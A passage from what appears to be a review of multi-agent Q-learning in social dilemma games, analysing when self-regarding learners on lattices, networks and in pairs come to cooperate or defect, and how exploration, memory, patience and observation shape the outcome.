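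The proof uses the fact that small changes in the Q-values near such an equilibrium do not alter anyone's preferred action. Each player therefore faces others whose behaviour stays the same on average, and its errors shrink as they would for a single learner in a fixed environment. This justifies assuming steady neighbours close to an equilibrium, but not earlier in learning, when preferences are still changing.

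The researchers applied the test to two Q-learners in a one-shot donation game. "One-shot" means that the players don't condition their actions on earlier rounds, although they play many rounds while they learn. Each player has a single state, so the future terms cancel and the Q-value gap is −c at every exploration rate. Mutual defection is therefore the only best-response equilibrium. The researchers also describe a state in which too little exploration can sustain cooperation, although defection is still the better action there.

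They obtained the same result for public goods games on networks, in which group members decide whether to contribute to a pool that is then multiplied and shared equally. Defection is the only best-response equilibrium as long as the game stays the same from round to round. Cooperation can also be such an equilibrium in repeated games where players observe one another's last moves and value the future enough.

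Their equations also cover the weak dilemma. For two players, the gap is −(b − 1)(1 − ε/2) if the partner prefers cooperation and −(b − 1)ε/2 if it prefers defection. With b = 1.4 and ε = 0.02, these gaps are −0.396 and −0.004. Mutual defection is again the only best-response equilibrium, but its stability depends on exploration. Without exploration, the second gap would be zero and the test would be inconclusive.

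The earlier derivation makes it possible to extend the test to self-regarding learners on a grid. Once everyone's preferences are fixed, a neighbour's next action depends only on its own last action and on chance, so the player cannot influence it. The gap is then −n(b − 1) in the weak dilemma, where n is the average number of cooperating neighbours. Exploration keeps n above zero for any player with at least one neighbour. "Always defect" is therefore the only pattern that passes the test, on the square lattice or any other network. The donation game gives the same result.

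The proof assumes that learning is slow enough for play to settle into its long-run pattern before the tables change much. The lattice simulations use learning rates of 0.75 or 0.8, which are far from slow. For those simulations, the test gives the direction of the incentive but does not establish the final cooperation level.

### Outcomes on other networks

If this explanation is right, the shape of the network should matter little to players who compare only their own payoffs. The clearest tests use myopic best response, a simpler rule than Q-learning. Each player chooses the action that would have earned it more against its neighbours' actions in the last round.

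Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, simulated best response on lattices, random networks, small-world networks and scale-free networks, in which a few players have very many neighbours. When half the players cooperated at the start, the final levels of cooperation were practically the same on every network as in a population where everyone plays everyone else. Longer runs and one-at-a-time updating did not change this. The main exceptions occurred on lattices in coordination games, where a player does better by matching its partner's action, so they do not bear directly on the prisoner's dilemma. Under imitation, the network often made a large difference.

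Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared several learning rules on artificial networks of 1,000 players, with ten neighbours each on average, and on two real communication networks. Under their version of best response, players changed their probability of cooperating in small steps. In a strict dilemma with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, everyone ended up defecting on every network. In the weak version, with S = 0, some cooperation remained but was still declining slowly. They attribute the remaining cooperation to the two actions having equal payoffs against a defector.

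Their comparison changes the payoff S while keeping the learning rule and the networks the same, unlike the simulations of self-regarding Q-learners described earlier. The result fits the prediction that cooperation collapses fully in a strict dilemma but may collapse only partly in a weak one. Because the decline is slow, a low, apparently steady level of cooperation may not be the final one.

Best-response players know exactly what their neighbours did, so they don't defect for lack of that information. But they consider only the next round, not how their neighbours might respond. Their behaviour is therefore good evidence about the immediate incentive but weaker evidence about Q-learners, who can learn about later consequences through their payoffs.

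Not every rule for learning from one's own payoffs leads to defection. Cimini and Sánchez also simulated players who become more likely to repeat an action when its payoff exceeds a target, called an aspiration level, and less likely when it falls short. When the target lay between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, 30 to 40 per cent of players cooperated on every network. These players never estimate which action has the higher payoff. A cooperator whose payoff exceeds its target becomes more likely to cooperate again, even if defecting would earn it more. The incentive explanation applies to Q-learners because they compare the values of the two actions.

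*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) suggested that networks might play no role under any rule that ignores neighbours' payoffs, and Cimini and Sánchez later concluded that this was generally true. Ezaki and Masuda (2017) found an exception in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*. They placed 100 aspiration learners on a ring to play the donation game and compared fixed neighbours with neighbours who changed after every round. With two neighbours each and a benefit six times the cost, players cooperated more when their neighbours were fixed, and cooperators tended to be next to each other. With a benefit only twice the cost, fixed neighbours made little difference.

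The payoffs may explain why. Ezaki and Masuda averaged payoffs over the neighbours and, in one set of runs, used a target of 1. With B = 6 and c = 1, a cooperator earns 2 if one of its two neighbours cooperates and 5 if both do, so either payoff satisfies it. With B = 2, it earns 0 or 1 and never exceeds its target. The advantage of fixed neighbours shrank as players had more of them, which may be why Cimini and Sánchez, whose artificial networks had ten neighbours per player, did not see it. Ezaki and Masuda also averaged over only the first 25 rounds, so their result may not show how such players behave in the long run.

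Networks can therefore affect whether players cooperate even when the players know only their own payoffs. This exception doesn't refute the argument about Q-learners, because an aspiration learner can keep cooperating without learning that defection would give it a higher payoff.

### When neighbours respond

The most important limit of the incentive argument is its assumption that partners don't respond to a player's choices, since real neighbours learn too. Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, study independent learners in populations so large that each player has a negligible effect on any other, which makes the assumption nearly exact. In Zhang and colleagues' population of 10,000, for example, a player who switched to defection would lower a cooperating partner's average payoff by less than 0.0005.

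When a player on the lattice switches to defection, each cooperating neighbour loses 1 from a payoff of at most 4. The neighbour may then change its own behaviour, which will affect the first player's payoff. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) treats each of two learners as facing, at any given moment, a fixed environment set by the other's current strategy. That environment changes whenever the other learner revises its strategy, so a calculation that holds at one moment may not hold later.

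Cooperation could be the better choice if neighbours responded quickly to defection. Take the player with four cooperating neighbours again, with b = 1.4 and γ = 0.8. Permanent cooperation gives it a discounted total of 20. If it starts defecting and all four neighbours keep cooperating for m more rounds before defecting for good, it receives 5.6 in each of those rounds and nothing afterwards. Its discounted total is then 28 × (1 − 0.8^m), which is about 18.8 for m = 5 and 20.7 for m = 6. Defecting would therefore yield less than cooperating if all the neighbours stopped cooperating within five rounds.

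Self-regarding neighbours have no direct way to respond like this. Suppose one of them has been earning 4 from cooperation and now earns 3. Its value for continued cooperation falls from 20 towards 15, reaching about 18.6 after two rounds. It switches to defection if its learned value for defecting is 19, but keeps cooperating if that value is 4.2, as it would be after a single trial. Its reaction depends on what it learned before, and would be the same if another of its neighbours had defected. A player on the lattice therefore cannot count on a prompt response to its own defection.

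In a pair, each player gets its whole payoff from one partner, so the two Q-tables can influence each other much more strongly. This may be why the self-regarding pairs described earlier could sustain mutual cooperation in the donation game when the cost was low, even though the calculation with a fixed partner gives a gap of −c at any cost. Their cooperation is direct evidence that the argument for "any network" can fail when players learn fast enough to affect each other's behaviour before their values settle.

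*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies another kind of learner, which gradually adjusts how it responds to a partner's last move in whichever direction raises its own payoff. Pairs of these learners end up defecting, and so do whole populations in which everyone learns at the same rate. When learning rates vary, however, the population settles on generous forms of tit-for-tat, which usually return cooperation and sometimes forgive a defection. Each player still seeks only its own payoff, but the mix of learners changes which behaviour raises it.

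The network can also matter when players can respond to each other's moves. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, simulated 32 learners that used neural networks instead of Q-tables, in a donation game with a benefit five times the cost. Each learner played one neighbour at a time and saw that neighbour's previous action. On random networks with more than about a fifth of all possible links, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Mutual defection was less common on sparser networks, which had longer paths between players. In scale-free networks with an average path of more than three links, it made up no more than 60 per cent of interactions. The learners maximized only their own rewards in all of these networks, so a selfish reward alone does not determine the outcome when players can base their actions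 on what a partner did.

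## The view that collapse depends on what learners observe and how far ahead they look

The argument from rewards assumes that neighbours respond slowly or not at all. If they respond quickly and predictably, a player can increase its own reward by cooperating. Li Chen, Jiqiang Zhang and their colleagues argue that Q-learners can learn this if they observe others, retain past experience and give weight to future rewards.

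Zheng and colleagues write in their review that a player who sees only its own last action has too little information about its surroundings, but that too much detail can exceed its capacity to learn. On this view, self-regarding learners defect because of how modellers have set them up. Giving them a different state, a lower learning rate and a higher discount factor could change the outcome even if the reward stayed the same.

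### Two players who see both last actions

The group's clearest evidence comes from pairs of learners. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) simulated two Q-learners who each observe both players' last actions. Each learner therefore has four states, CC, CD, DC and DD, with its own action written first. They play the donation game with B = 1 + c, and here c = 0.2 and the exploration rate is 0.01. The outcome depends on the learning rate and the discount factor.

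| α | γ | What the pair does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Cooperates nearly all the time |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Switches between long periods of mutual cooperation and mutual defection |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Defects nearly all the time |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Mostly defects, with brief returns to cooperation |

In the first row, both players learn win-stay, lose-shift. A player with this strategy repeats its action after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. It therefore cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects if they did different things. When one player defects by chance, both defect in the next round, and then both cooperate again. The defector earns more than it would from mutual cooperation in the round when it defects alone, but less in the next round.

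This requires little patience. Ku and colleagues use the payoffs B = 1.1 and c = 0.1 on the lattice. If both players follow win-stay, lose-shift with these payoffs, a player who keeps cooperating earns 1 in this round and 1 in the next, while a player who defects earns 1.1 and then 0. The payoffs are the same in both cases from the third round on. Cooperation is therefore better if 1 + γ is greater than 1.1, which means γ only has to exceed 0.1.

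*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* gives the general condition, γ > c/(B − c), for win-stay, lose-shift to be stable among slow learners. It finds one other stable way to cooperate, grim trigger, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation. Grim trigger needs a little less patience, γ > c/B, but a single exploratory defection ends cooperation until both players happen to cooperate in the same round. Tit-for-tat is not stable because a patient learner playing against it does best by always cooperating, even after a defection, and so stops retaliating, while an impatient learner does best by always defecting.

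Mutual defection is also stable, whatever the discount factor γ. Learners may therefore never reach cooperation, even when γ meets the condition for it to last.

### Reaching cooperation is harder than keeping it

Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied the two problems separately. Their learners also see both players' last actions, but use an algorithm closely related to Q-learning. Its update uses the average value of the actions in the next state, weighted by how often the player takes each one, instead of the highest value.

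They first included exploration in the stability condition for win-stay, lose-shift. When B = 1 + c, the condition simplifies to γ > c/(1 − ε)². At c = 0.1, increasing ε from 0 to 0.01 raises the required discount factor only from 0.1 to 0.102, so occasional random moves hardly affect stability.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and no randomness in the updates, at most 40 to 50 per cent of starting tables led to this strategy, and the share was that high only when the learning and exploration rates were below about 0.1. With a learning rate of 1, the share never exceeded 1.6 per cent, whatever the other settings.

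When Barfuss and Meylahn restored randomness to the updates, the share of pairs using win-stay, lose-shift rose above 80 per cent. Randomness can move learners out of any strategy, but win-stay, lose-shift seems harder to leave than defection or grim trigger, so pairs gradually accumulate there. This takes on the order of a million rounds when players update after every round.

Ding and colleagues found another obstacle, which arises when one player puts up with being exploited. Suppose that a player has just cooperated while its partner defected. It can retaliate, which costs both players a round of cooperation before they resume. Or it can tolerate the defection and keep cooperating, while the partner alternates between cooperating and exploiting it. The values of these two choices are

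retaliate: γ/(1 − γ)

tolerate: (1 − cγ)/(1 − γ²)

Retaliating is worth more than tolerating exploitation if γ² + (1 + c)γ > 1. With c = 0.1, this requires a discount factor γ above 0.59. At γ = 0.9, retaliating is worth 9 and tolerating about 4.8. At γ = 0.5, retaliating is worth 1 and tolerating about 1.27, so the player tolerates exploitation and its partner learns to exploit it.

A milder dilemma needs slightly more patience here, with a threshold of only 0.57 at c = 0.2. Learners lose less from being exploited when c is small, so tolerating it is more tempting. Ding and colleagues describe tolerance as a warning sign that cooperation is about to break down.

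This threshold is much higher than 0.1 because the two calculations assume different partners. A partner who follows win-stay, lose-shift defects again after exploiting someone, so the victim gains nothing by being tolerant. The partner in Ding and colleagues' calculation cooperates every second round, so a tolerant victim still earns something.

Ding and colleagues also derived a boundary for the learning rate, α = c/(1 + c − γ²). At γ = 0.9, the boundary is about 0.51 for c = 0.2 and 0.34 for c = 0.1. In their simulations at c = 0.2, high cooperation occurred where α was below this boundary and γ was above its threshold.

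It is less clear why the formula fits. Ding and colleagues derived it by working out when one unexpected defection would make an exploiter indifferent between exploiting and cooperating. Taken alone, this derivation suggests that fast learners should give up exploitation more readily. Their broader explanation is that cooperation requires each player to predict the other, and that fast learners change their preferences too often to be predictable.

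### Which action the player sees

Observing the partner does not always help cooperation. Zheng and colleagues studied pairs of players with two-row tables at c = 0.2, varying the learning rate and the discount factor. They found no cooperation at any combination of the two when each player saw only its partner's last action. When each saw only its own last action, cooperation reached about 0.8 at low learning rates and high discount factors.

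The update rule suggests why seeing only the partner's action works so badly. A player's next state is just its partner's action in the current round, and because both players choose at the same time, the player's own action cannot affect it. The future terms therefore cancel when cooperation is compared with defection, as they did for self-regarding learners with steady neighbours. If both players' preferences stay fixed, the Q-value gap is −c in both rows, however patient the player is.

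The partner may well retaliate a round later. The loss then lowers the value of whatever action the player takes in that round, because the table does not record that the player provoked the retaliation. Zheng and colleagues make the related point that such players cannot directly determine their state and so cannot enforce anything like punishment.

A learner that sees both its own last action and its partner's avoids this problem, because cooperating and defecting lead to different rows of its Q-table. Win-stay, lose-shift also requires seeing both actions, because after a partner's defection, the player should switch to defection if it cooperated and to cooperation if it defected.

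Zheng and colleagues also tried a mixed pair, in which both players saw the last action of the same player. The pair reached cooperation about ten times faster than players who each saw only their own last action. At c = 0.3, the pair's average cooperation level was about 0.25, compared with 0.15. Responding to the same event apparently helped the players coordinate.

### From pairs to the lattice

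The group reports the same broad effects of memory and patience on a lattice. *The emergence of cooperation via Q-learning in spatial donation game* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2024) found that cooperation emerges among Q-learners without imitation, and that a lower learning rate (longer memory) and a higher discount factor (more patience) make it more likely. In their review, Zheng and colleagues describe a neural-network model in which raising the discount factor enlarged the groups of cooperators until everyone cooperated.

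Public goods games provide similar evidence. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024), players observe whether cooperators or defectors are more numerous around them. Cooperation emerges mainly in a low-payoff state, from which players can hope to reach a state with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. According to the review, these learners cooperate at much lower returns on contributions than Fermi imitators do.

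The best evidence that responsive neighbours matter comes from a mixed population. In *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) placed Q-learners among tit-for-tat players and grouped the learners by how many of their four neighbours played tit-for-tat. Learners with no such neighbour preferred defection in all ten states of their Q-table. Those with one began to choose cooperation, and those with two or more preferred cooperation in every state.

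All of these learners sought only their own reward, so the difference must come from their neighbours. Learners found out that cooperation brought cooperation in return when their neighbours reliably reciprocated, but not when all their neighbours were also learners. This leaves unexplained how a population without fixed reciprocators could begin to cooperate.

### How cooperation varies with the number of neighbours

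Ku and colleagues studied such a population, in which every player is a Q-learner who counts cooperating neighbours. They kept the game and learning parameters described earlier, varied the number of neighbours, k, from 1 to 12, and averaged 50 runs for each value.

Each player has k neighbours, drawn at random from the four nearest sites when k is 4 or less. Larger neighbourhoods add diagonal sites and then sites two steps away. A player with k neighbours has k + 1 states, so its Q-table grows from 4 entries to 26 as k increases.

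Cooperation rises with k at first, peaks at three neighbours (at about 0.29, as calculated earlier) and then declines. The same pattern appears on scale-free networks, where players with four neighbours cooperate most and the best-connected players hardly cooperate at all. Under imitation, by contrast, well-connected players usually do the most to sustain cooperation.

At every neighbourhood size, players are more likely to prefer cooperation when a larger share of their neighbours has cooperated. Behavioural economists find similar conditional cooperation among people. For almost any share, this preference is most common when players have three neighbours. The advantage is slight at each share, but together these differences produce a clearly higher level of cooperation.

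| Neighbours | Average spell of cooperation | Average spell of defection | Share of rounds in which a player switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very short | Very long | About 0.02 |
| 2 | About 8 rounds | About 20 rounds | About 0.089 |
| 3 | About 6 rounds | About 15 rounds | Higher than with 2 |
| 12 | About 1 round | About 13 rounds (calculated) | About 0.14 |

The calculated figure comes from the switching rate. A player who switches in 14 per cent of rounds completes one spell of cooperation and one of defection about every 14 rounds, which implies that about 7 per cent of players cooperate when everyone has twelve neighbours. This is far below the peak but well above the 0.5 per cent that exploration alone would produce.

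### Too little information and too much

Ku and colleagues treat the number of neighbours as a measure of information. They argue that players with one neighbour have too little information to detect opportunities for reciprocity and settle into defection. Players with many neighbours face more states than they can learn about, so they never form a stable policy and keep switching. Three or four neighbours give players enough information to respond to their surroundings while keeping the Q-table small enough to fill.

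Another possible explanation for the result with one neighbour is that the player's state leaves out its own action. The state is then only the neighbour's last action, as it was for the pairs that failed to cooperate at any setting. Many of the pairs who saw only their own actions did cooperate, although they had no more information.

The way players draw their neighbours may also matter. Ku and colleagues do not say whether the links are mutual. If they are not, the chance that a player's neighbour also observes that player is one in four when each player has one neighbour, three in four with three, and 100% with four. A neighbour that does not observe a player cannot reciprocate. One-way links cannot explain the whole pattern, because cooperation also peaks at an intermediate number of neighbours on scale-free networks, where links are normally mutual.

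Ku and colleagues support their account of large neighbourhoods with the effect of the learning rate, α. Increasing α lowers cooperation in small neighbourhoods but raises it in large ones. They reason that players with few states have plenty of experience and do worse when they forget it, while players with many states do better when they learn more from each rare experience. This finding qualifies the general advice that slow learning favours cooperation.

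However, rare states can't fully explain the results with twelve neighbours. If 7 per cent of players cooperate independently of one another, a player spends more than 99 per cent of its time in the four states from 0 to 3 cooperating neighbours. Even the least common of these would occur about 80,000 times in 2 million rounds, and the player would try the less-favoured action there several hundred times while exploring, which should be plenty at a learning rate of 0.1.

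Frequent switching may also have a simpler cause. A player with a fixed policy of cooperating whenever at least two of its twelve neighbours did so will switch often, because that number changes from round to round. Checking whether players' preferences change, or only their states, would distinguish the two causes.

Ku and colleagues also developed a theory that ignores where players stand. It uses the share of players in the simulations who prefer cooperation in each state s. Adjusting this share for exploration, as in the earlier formula for f_C, gives p(C | s), the probability that a player in that state cooperates. The theory then assumes that a player and all its neighbours are in the same state and choose independently. The next count of cooperating neighbours is therefore the number of successes in k independent trials, each with probability p(C | s). For example, if players cooperate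 with probability 0.4 after seeing two of three neighbours cooperate, the next count is 1.2 on average. Repeating this step gives the long-run share of time players spend in each state, which determines the cooperation level.

The theory reproduces the rise and fall of cooperation with k, so clusters are not needed to produce the overall pattern. It is least accurate for two to four neighbours, where neighbours' choices are correlated, and local structure seems to affect the level of cooperation near the peak. Because the theory takes players' preferences from the simulations, it explains how those preferences combine into a level of cooperation but not why players acquire them.

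### Why the lattice seems to demand more patience

The discount factor γ affects cooperation on the lattice more than the learning rate does. In Ku and colleagues' model, players cooperate at more than a negligible level only when γ is above 0.7, much higher than the calculations for pairs require at the same payoffs.

| Result | What players observe | γ needed at c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger is stable in pairs (*Learning to cooperate in a changing world*) | Both last actions | Above 0.09 |
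| Win-stay, lose-shift is stable in pairs (*Learning to cooperate in a changing world*) | Both last actions | Above 0.1 |
| Players in pairs retaliate instead of tolerating exploitation (Ding and colleagues) | Both last actions | Above 0.59 |
| More than negligible cooperation on the lattice (Ku and colleagues) | Number of cooperating neighbours | Above 0.7 |

The first three thresholds do not apply to Ku and colleagues' model, because players there observe their neighbours' actions but not their own. All players choose at the same time, so a player's action cannot change the count that forms its next state. The future terms cancel again, and if all preferences stayed fixed, every player's gap would settle at −0.1 in every state. This holds for any discount factor and any number of neighbours. Ku and colleagues' theory does not conflict with this result, because it does not address whether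 a player's preferences are the best ones.

The cooperation in their simulations must therefore depend on tables that keep changing. Patience could then matter because of when each entry is updated. A player updates its values for cooperating mostly during spells of cooperation. If its neighbours respond by cooperating more during those spells, those values rise, even though no single act of cooperation raised the next count. A higher discount factor gives these better next states more weight. This is a conjecture, but one could test it by adding the player's own last action to the state and checking whether cooperation survives at lower discount factors.

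Even with that addition, reciprocity would be harder on a lattice than in a pair. A player can't tell from a count which neighbour defected, and it has to play the same action against all its neighbours anyway. If it retaliates against one defector, it also defects against three cooperators, who may then retaliate.

Lattice neighbours are also less likely to react to a defection than a partner in a pair. One player's defection lowers each neighbour's count of cooperators by only one, and a neighbour changes its behaviour only if it prefers cooperation at the higher count and defection at the lower one. In a pair, a single defection always moves a win-stay, lose-shift partner from cooperation to defection.

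Players would also find it harder to resume cooperation together. Two players who both use win-stay, lose-shift know when they have both defected, and both return to cooperation in the next round. But adjacent players on a square lattice share no nearest neighbours, so each sees a different group. They may therefore be in different states, with one player's state leading it to cooperate while the other defects.

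Patience matters more when neighbours respond slowly. Suppose that cooperating once lowers a player's payoff by c now and raises it by B, once, after d rounds. Cooperating is worthwhile if γ^d is greater than c/B, which is 0.091 at Ku and colleagues' payoffs. With γ = 0.9, the benefit can arrive up to 22 rounds later, but with γ = 0.7 it has to arrive within 6. In their simulations with three neighbours, players defect for about 15 rounds at a time. If a player's cooperation took that long to change a neighbour's behaviour, it would be worthwhile at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.7. The calculation leaves out partial and repeated responses, so it can only suggest why the threshold is high.

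### How much cooperation the right conditions produce

Ku and colleagues study a mild dilemma in which players have long memories, value the future highly and learn for 2 million rounds. Yet only about three in ten players cooperate, even at the neighbourhood size that most favours cooperation. Under similar settings, pairs of players who see both actions reach nearly full cooperation, even when the cost of cooperating is twice as high.

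With three or four neighbours, the average Q-value gap is negative in every state. It is closest to zero when all neighbours have cooperated and most negative when few or none have. The average learner therefore prefers exploiting cooperation to reciprocating it, though it favours defection less strongly when its neighbours cooperate. Only a minority of individuals prefer cooperation.

The number of neighbours, k, is also an imperfect measure of how much information a player has, because changing it alters how many others a player's action affects and how much each neighbour contributes to the player's average payoff. A direct test would keep four neighbours in the game and vary how many of them each player can observe. If cooperation still peaked at an intermediate number, information would be the likely cause.

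Comparison with self-regarding learners gives the view some support. Mangold and colleagues' players learn faster and are less patient than Ku and colleagues', so their defection could reflect short memory and limited patience as well as what they observe. Du and colleagues' plain learners have neither limitation but also cooperate little, which suggests that longer memory and more patience are not enough to produce much cooperation on a lattice. However, Du and colleagues used the weak dilemma, with temptations that can be much stronger than Ku and colleagues' cost of 0.1, so the comparison cannot show that observing neighbours would have made the difference.

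## Whether the remaining cooperation is learned

On a full lattice of self-regarding learners, cooperation seems to stop falling at a low level that is still above ε/2. Missing information, selfish rewards and the wrong learning conditions could each explain why cooperation falls, but not why it stops falling there. The remaining cooperators may have learned something useful, but they may also be indifferent between the two actions, exploring, or relying on out-of-date values.

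### The idea that players learn to avoid universal defection

Mangold and colleagues think players learn that nobody earns anything when everyone defects. A self-regarding learner cannot learn this as stated, because its table has no entry for what everyone does. When its four neighbors all defect, it can learn that defecting earns nothing. But in the weak dilemma cooperating also earns nothing in that situation, so that lesson gives it no reason to cooperate.

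The zero payoff for mutual defection cannot by itself affect how often players cooperate. If every payoff were 1 higher, mutual defection would yield 1 per neighbour, and each player on a full lattice would earn 4 more per round. This would add 4/(1 − γ), or 20 at γ = 0.8, to the long-run value of every action. If the initial Q-values were also 20 higher, the differences between Q-values would be the same in every round, so players would make the same moves and cooperate just as often.

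A weaker version of the idea could still be right. As defection spreads, the value of defecting falls. Some players may then switch to cooperation because its old value is now higher, without needing to know anything about universal defection.

### When both actions earn nothing

Such switching is easy to produce in the weak dilemma. Take a player with one cooperating neighbour, with b = 1.4, α = 0.75 and γ = 0.8. Once its table has settled, defecting is worth 7 and cooperating 6.6 in both rows. The neighbour then switches to defection, and all four neighbours keep defecting. The player defects and earns nothing, so

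Q(D, D) = 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × (0 + 0.8 × 7) = 5.95

This is less than 6.6, so the player cooperates in the next round, although that earns nothing either. Without exploration, the update rule gives D, C, D, D, C, C, C, D as the player's first eight moves. An entry falls when the player uses it and otherwise stays the same, so the player soon switches to the other action. The payoffs and the rule are the same for both actions, so in the long run the player would cooperate about half the time.

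Real neighbours would not leave the player alone for that long. When the player cooperates, each defecting neighbour earns 1.4, which reinforces that neighbour's defection. When a neighbour cooperates, the player earns more by defecting again. Cooperation could therefore stay near a low level. If it became rarer, more players would face a tie between the two actions and some would drift into cooperation. If it became more common, the incentive to defect would return. This would produce a stable mixture at any b without any player learning that cooperation is beneficial.

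*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* supports one step of this account. When two learners observe both players' last actions, their pattern of behaviour is easier to disrupt if the Q-values of the two actions are close, because chance can then change which value is higher. A boundary based on this idea predicted well which settings lead to mostly cooperative play.

The drift would stop in a strict dilemma. If S were −0.1, the same player would lose 0.4 whenever it cooperated among four defectors, and it would settle on defection once learning had overwritten its old Q-values.

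### Lattices with empty sites

Ties are easiest to see on Mangold and colleagues' diluted lattices, where some sites are empty and players cannot move. Cooperation rises steadily as player density falls, and at low densities it hardly depends on b.

As calculated earlier, coin-flipping by players without neighbours adds about 33 percentage points to the cooperation level at a density of 0.1, but only about 3 at a density of 0.5. These players have nobody to cooperate with, so most of the cooperation measured at a density of 0.1 may benefit no one.

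The estimate of 33 points applies if the program breaks ties at random. With a program that always took the first action on its list, isolated players at a density of 0.1 would add about 65 percentage points if cooperation came first and less than one if defection did.

Isolation explains little of the cooperation at a density of 0.5, but players with neighbours also face more ties there than on a full lattice. A tie occurs when none of a player's neighbours cooperates. If players occupy a share ρ of the sites and a share f of them cooperate independently, the probability of a tie is (1 − ρf)⁴. For f = 0.2, this is 41 per cent on a full lattice, 66 per cent at a density of 0.5 and 92 per cent at a density of 0.1. Ties can therefore account for the general rise in cooperation as density falls. The results for the full lattice fit this explanation but do not confirm it, because ties there last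 only while all four neighbours defect.

Ties are not necessary for cooperation on a lattice either. In Ku and colleagues' game, a player always loses 0.1 by cooperating with a defector, yet about three in ten players cooperate when each has three neighbours. However, those players observe their neighbours, so something else may sustain their cooperation.

### What exploration adds

Exploration alone makes settled defectors cooperate only at the minimum rate of ε/2, usually for one turn at a time. With ε = 0.02, a settled defector that cooperates by chance defects on its next turn 99 times in 100, so spells of cooperation that typically last several turns must have another cause.

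In the reputation model of Li and colleagues, cooperation rises slightly as the baseline exploration rate increases from very small values, then drops markedly to below one half, and finally approaches one half as the rate nears 1. It approaches one half because players who always explore choose at random. If the players' Q-tables stayed the same, more exploration would only move cooperation closer to one half, so the drop below one half can happen only if the tables come to favour cooperation less often.

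Between two learners, exploration can start cooperation that then continues by itself. Moriyama, Nakase and colleagues, in *The resilience of cooperation in a dilemma game*, simulated two Q-learners with a single state, so each table had two entries, Q(C) and Q(D). The game was a strict dilemma with T = 5, R = 4.1, P = 1 and S = 0. With ε = 0.1, two settled defectors would both cooperate in 0.25 per cent of games through exploration alone. In 100 runs of 1,000 games, both learners cooperated in about 11 per cent of games.

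After a long period of mutual defection, Q(D) is close to 1. If Q(C) is 0 and both players happen to cooperate, one update with α = 0.25 raises Q(C) to 0.25 × 4.1 = 1.025, so both then prefer cooperation. With R = 4 or less, a single chance encounter would not have been enough. The preference lasted 73 games on average, until a player's own exploratory defections raised Q(D) far enough or a defection by the partner pulled Q(C) down. The discount factor was zero, so the players weren't cooperating for the sake of future rewards.

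### How a pair can misjudge defection

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* describes a more lasting form of this error. Two single-state Q-learners with the same starting values play the donation game and learn slowly. While both prefer cooperation, their occasional defections earn more, and Q(D) gradually rises above Q(C). Both then switch to defection. They now update Q(D) almost every round, so it falls quickly, while Q(C) hardly changes and still reflects the earlier period of mutual cooperation. Once Q(D) drops below Q(C), both go back to cooperating.

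The values therefore stay close to the line where Q(C) = Q(D), and the pair keeps crossing it. The researchers call this a pseudo-equilibrium. It exists when

ε < 1 − √(c/B)

The limit is about 0.29 when B = 2c and 0.5 when B = 4c. It follows from the average payoffs. Suppose that the two players always change preference together and prefer each action half the time, with B = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.1. A player's partner then cooperates in 90.5 per cent of the rounds in which the player cooperates, but in only 9.5 per cent of those in which it defects. The player therefore earns 0.81 on average when it cooperates and 0.19 when it defects, even though defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating if the partner's action is held fixed. In general, the player's average payoff is B(1 − ε)² − c higher in rounds in which it cooperates, and this difference is positive exactly when ε is below the limit.

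The share of time for which the pair prefers cooperation is

1/2 + √[(B(1 − ε)² − c)/(B − c)] / [2(1 − ε)]

| Exploration rate | B = 2c | B = 4c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 93.7% | 98.0% |
| 0.25 | 73.6% | 93.0% |
| 0.4 | No pseudo-equilibrium | 81.9% |

The agents learn this cooperation in the sense that their Q-tables give it a higher value than defection, but the researchers attribute it to insufficient exploration and biased estimates. It also requires sufficiently optimistic starting values. Other pairs end in mutual defection.

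Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, earlier found the same limit in a game where two players can each invest two dollars in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Apart from a constant payment of 2, this is a donation game with benefit B = g and cost c = 2 − g. In simulations with ε = 0.1 and optimistic starting values, the learners settled on defection only when g was low. At higher values of g, they moved between cooperation and defection in irregular cycles and cooperated much of the time.

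Banchio and Mantegazza call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. The players explore independently, but their estimates become correlated because each payoff depends on both players' actions. Their proof assumes equal starting values. If the starting values differ, the estimates can behave chaotically, although they stay around the same line. The coupling disappears if the algorithm updates the values of both actions at the same speed, so the error comes from the neglected entry.

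Pairs that start badly may find it hard to recover. *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) describes phases of frequent cooperation that alternate with long traps of mutual defection. To escape a trap, both players have to try cooperation at the same time, and independent random shocks to their payoffs make this harder. On a lattice, each player's payoff also depends on three other neighbours, who do not play against its partner. This probably has a similar effect.

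### Cooperation that lasts for a long time but not for good

Even a very long run of cooperation may be temporary. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, simulated two learners in a strict dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The learners used Boltzmann exploration, in which the probability of choosing an action rises smoothly with its estimated value. One pair with α = 0.01 and γ = 0.8 settled into mutual cooperation that lasted about two million steps before breaking down.

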